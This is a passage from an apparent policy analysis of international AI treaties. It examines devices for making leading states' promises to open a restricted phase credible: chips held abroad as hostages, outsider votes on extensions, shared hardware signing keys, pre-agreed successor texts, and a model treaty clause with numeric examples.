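Weights also lose value as better models appear. If a hostage worth 50 loses half its value each year, the latest believable date is only 2.3 years away. Every new model would have to be locked up in the same way, and someone would have to check that no other copy existed.

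The foreign companies that dominate parts of the chip supply could withhold new deliveries in any year, so their leverage would last as long as the leaders needed new chips, though they would lose their largest customers by using it.

There is little historical evidence on stronger parties giving hostages, meaning money or property handed over to guarantee a promise. The nearest example in the earlier cases is Iran's frozen oil money, but there the stronger side held the weaker side's property.

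### Votes on any extension

An AI deal could let the leaders prolong the closed phase only if the outsiders consent in a separate vote. In 1995 the nuclear powers courted the NPT's other members because they needed their votes to extend the treaty, but they largely stopped needing them once the treaty was permanent. For the outsiders to keep their leverage, an AI agreement would have to require a new vote for each extension.

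In the earlier renewal example, giving the outsider a vote achieved little because it preferred the closed deal, worth 3, to an arms race, worth 1. If the deal instead opens by default when the outsider votes no, refusing gives it the open deal, worth 6, and the leaders must offer at least that much to win its consent.

The two leaders may be able to win an extension by compensating outsiders. Staying closed is worth 3 more to each leader than opening, or 6 in all, and one outsider needs only 3 more to agree. With three outsiders and majority voting, the leaders would have to give up their whole gain of 6 to win two votes. If pressure or a private favour led one outsider to accept less, they would secure the extension and leave the third outsider with nothing extra. Unanimity would raise the required compensation to 9, more than the leaders' gain, but any one government could then hold up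 the rest.

The voting shares need as much care as the right to vote. In Forethought's draft, votes follow investment. The United States has 52 percent, the other founders together have 15 percent, countries that observe the rules share 10 percent, and later investors can buy the remaining 23 percent. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so no amendment can pass without the United States. The founders' combined 67 percent is just enough to remove the deadline for definitive arrangements without outside support.

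### Outsiders in verification from the first day

If outsiders help verify the agreement from the start, the leaders need them every year, and the penalty outsiders can impose shrinks more slowly. If it shrank by 10 percent a year instead of 20, the latest believable date for opening up the deal would be 3.8 years away. Inspectors would also learn whether chips were missing or a model was close to a threshold.

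Intelsat's members had this kind of leverage every year because Intelsat needed their ground stations. Being inspected, as the NPT's non-nuclear members are, would not give countries enough leverage.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors could tell them apart only with access that would also expose industrial and military secrets. The leading country might trust neutral inspectors more than its rival's, but neutral countries have intelligence services too, and a leak could spread the methods the agreement was meant to contain.

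Chips could also make foreign inspectors unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would work only with a valid signature from a verifier, and rates this as moderately feasible and two to five years away. If the leaders alone held the signing keys, outsiders would lose the yearly leverage that inspection gave them.

Outsiders should therefore ask for signing keys as well as places on inspection teams. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system in which an update takes effect only if a set number of parties sign it, such as five out of seven. If the United States and China together held four of the seven keys, they would need at least one outsider's signature each time they renewed the rules.

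### A successor text agreed in advance

Negotiators could write the fuller agreement at the start and attach it to the interim one. The leaders could not then keep the deal closed by prolonging negotiations. In the model, this works like a default under which the deal opens, and it also settles what outsiders will receive.

Intelsat's founders took a small step in this direction by settling in advance who could join. But a finished text can still fail to win approval, as SALT II did in the Senate. Legislatures would therefore have to approve the interim agreement and its successor together, while the leaders still wanted other countries' signatures.

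Finke recommends limiting training immediately and giving a new organisation five years to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, because it would be very hard to write detailed rules now for technology that does not exist yet. The model is the 1985 ozone convention, under which governments first committed to research. If the parties could not accept the conditions after five years, they could agree to add two more years or end the agreement.

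Under Finke's plan, a deadlock could end the limits without giving outsiders anything. A compromise would be to settle in advance who votes, who receives benefits and who appoints the inspectors, and leave the technical thresholds until later. Rules on membership and voting should go out of date much more slowly than a limit on computing power.

### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

The first difference is speed. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, so the wait under a promise to open in five years would be more than eight times as long as that lead.

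Thresholds in computing power also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, five years after signing, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what originally took 2.4 × 10²⁶. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of progress. The draft would restrict research for this reason, but it is uncertain how well anyone could enforce that.

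Leverage could disappear just as quickly. If the outsiders' penalty halved every year, the latest believable date would be seven months away. A hostage worth 50 would extend that to about nineteen months. An AI agreement should therefore probably count its dates in months and back them with a trigger.

The second difference is that the leaders might outgrow any penalty. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". A penalty that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and such a country might no longer care what others thought of it. The table shows how the latest believable date, in years, changes as the yearly gain from staying closed grows.

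| Arrangement | Constant gain | Gain grows 2% a year | Gain grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 1.8 | 0.9 | None |
| Penalty shrinks 10% a year, not 20% | 3.8 | 1.7 | None |
| Hostage worth 50 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Hostage worth 50, and penalty shrinks 10% a year | 10.4 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Hostage always worth half the gain | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

When growth is fast, a hostage of fixed value stops working, but one whose value grows with the gain from staying closed still has some effect. A rule that a leader must always keep a third of its chips abroad is therefore better than a rule that sets a fixed number of chips. If the hostage were worth as much as staying closed, any opening date would be believable, but a leader would be very unlikely to hand over that much.

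Outsiders with nuclear weapons may have more leverage than this suggests. In the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI would be unlikely to remove a country's vulnerability to nuclear attack. If missile defences became much better, for example, an enemy could smuggle weapons into cities in advance. Nuclear-armed outsiders would therefore keep a threat that does not weaken as AI advances. But that threat would deter invasion better than it would enforce a treaty, because hardly anyone would believe a country would launch a nuclear attack over being denied a vote. Most outsiders have no nuclear weapons, and the argument gives them an unwelcome reason to want some.

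The third difference is that chips may be able to enforce an agreement as well as reveal violations. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which the rules in the chips can only become more permissive. When they sign, the leaders could use one to commit to a sequence of openings that neither could reverse alone.

Many chips already in use would lack such controls, and a government could claim that others had gone missing. The worst case Aarne and Petrie raise is that a state secretly learns to defeat the controls and then refuses to sign any update, so that everyone else stays bound by the old rules. They think an agreement that only verified behaviour might be more stable than one that locked the chips, because the other side could respond to cheating at once. Whoever held the keys would also have power over much of the world's computing. To limit that power, Aarne and Petrie suggest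 that the chips always permit small computations.

### The danger of opening too far

Many people who support an AI agreement would object to any automatic opening. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and they would let a small number of governments change the agreement so that its members could respond quickly. Supporters who object see a fixed opening date as dangerous because it could arrive before the technology is safe.

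The objection is strong against giving every country the right to train advanced models, but much weaker against sharing benefits, inspections and votes. Forethought's draft would let countries outside the project buy access to its models and receive a share of the profits if they trained nothing above 10²⁷ operations without permission. It would also include a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. An agreement could set firm dates for such benefits and for votes while keeping the ban on training in force.

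Sharing access still carries some risk, because users could use a model to cause harm. Scher and colleagues point out that developers had not managed to stop people from getting round their models' safeguards. The leaders would therefore have to withhold some abilities, and outsiders could not tell whether this was caution or favouritism unless the leaders' own citizens faced the same restrictions.

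Whether votes make the agreement less safe depends on what they can block. As Aarne and Petrie observe, if every approver must consent to a new restriction, the one most willing to take risks decides, and adding approvers makes this worse. If they must all consent to relaxing a restriction, the most cautious one decides, so outsiders could have a veto over loosening the limits without making the agreement more dangerous. In an emergency, the leaders could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after a few months unless the other members confirmed it.

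A harder problem is that offering benefits without the right to train closely resembles the NPT bargain. The resemblance is much weaker if the leaders also stop training, or train only in a joint project where outsiders have a vote.

### Why leaders might refuse to sign

Terms that are hard to escape may also be hard to agree on. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* models cooperation as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will have to live with the result for longer.

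In the model, this can prevent a deal. Staying closed is worth 10 a year more to the leaders than opening. If having no agreement were worth 4 a year more to them than an open one, then compared with having no agreement, they would gain 6 a year while the deal was closed and lose 4 a year afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, they would sign only if the closed phase lasted at least 4.8 years. Without a hostage, outsiders would not believe a promised opening date more than 1.8 years away, so no date would satisfy both sides. With a hostage worth 50, outsiders would believe a date up to 4.9 years away, so a deal would be possible only if the opening date were between 4.8 and 4.9 years away.

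In this example the hostage makes a deal possible, contrary to what the objection predicts. The leaders lose nothing by offering it if they keep their promise, while an earlier date leaves them worse off even if they are sincere. But they may not see it that way. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much control. A sincere government might also hesitate to bind a successor it could not predict.

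Leaders who badly want an agreement will accept much stricter terms. In the earlier renewal example, an arms race was worth 2 to each leader and an open deal was worth 7, so they would sign even if the deal opened on the first day. Fear of catastrophe has the same effect. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, a state keeps to an agreement if W × P × (1 − D) is less than 1. W is the value of winning the race relative to the present balance of power, P is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first wins, and D is the chance that the race ends in disaster. If W is 1.5 and P is 75 percent, the state keeps to the agreement as long as it thinks D is above about 11 percent.

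Commercial interests could make leaders less willing to open a deal to new members. Vaynman and Volpe propose "AI cartels" of leading states and companies, which would set standards that keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They expect companies to join partly because governments would pay them higher prices and partly to avoid being shut out of profitable markets. These advantages are worth more when fewer companies share them, so member companies would have a reason to oppose an opening date.

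### A model clause

The following clause combines the devices for a deal between two leading states.

1. The closed phase ends two years after this agreement takes effect, or ninety days after the Panel certifies that an AI system has passed the threshold in Annex A, whichever comes first.
2. On that day the successor agreement in Annex B, which the parties have already ratified, takes effect. It gives every state that observes the training limit the listed benefits, a part in inspections, and a vote on any change. It gives no state the right to train above the limit.
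3. The leading states may postpone that day once, for up to six months, if two-thirds of the outside states consent by secret ballot.
4. Outside states appoint most of the Panel. If a leading state denies the Panel access for thirty days, the threshold counts as passed.
5. Each leading state keeps a third of its most advanced AI chips in countries that the outside states choose, and may use them remotely. The host may disable them if that state withdraws or fails to carry out paragraph 2.
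6. Either leading state may tighten the training limit for everyone for ninety days. Loosening it requires the consent of the Panel, both leading states and two-thirds of the outside states.
7. The parties may not amend or revoke this article without the consent of two-thirds of the outside states.

The simplest way for a leader to break the deal is to wait two years and then refuse to open up. By then the outsiders' penalty is 96. If staying closed is still worth 100, the chips held abroad as a hostage must be worth at least 4. If the gain has grown by 5 percent a year, staying closed is worth 200 and the chips must be worth at least 104. Nobody could be sure at the signing that they would be worth that much, and a leader could shrink the hostage by hiding some of its chips at home.

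The host countries are another weak point. Most of them would depend on Washington or Beijing for trade or defence, and few would dare to switch off a superpower's chips. It would be safer if the chips stopped by themselves unless the outside states signed a renewal every three months. The hosts would then not have to act, but the leaders would complain, with some justification, that outsiders could stop the chips even if nobody had breached the deal.

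Paragraph 4 has a flaw that favours the outsiders. They want the opening to come soon and they appoint most of the people who can bring it forward, so they have both a reason and the means to certify too early that the threshold has been met. Leaders would probably insist on appointing an equal number. If a tied vote then meant waiting for the fixed date, outsiders could no longer bring the opening forward on their own, but they would wait at most two years longer.

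The leaders could also obey the clause but make it worthless. They could give outsiders access to an outdated model, though Annex B could prevent this by requiring them to offer outsiders whatever they offer their own public. They could instead settle the important questions privately and bring only minor ones to a vote, which would be harder to prevent. No treaty can stop two governments from reaching an understanding, as Washington and Moscow did when they kept the SALT limits in place through parallel statements that nobody else had to approve.

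The clause might well fail before any of this happens, because a government that expected to win the race would probably refuse paragraph 5. Outsiders would then learn that they could put little trust in its promise to open, while they could still refuse to sign.
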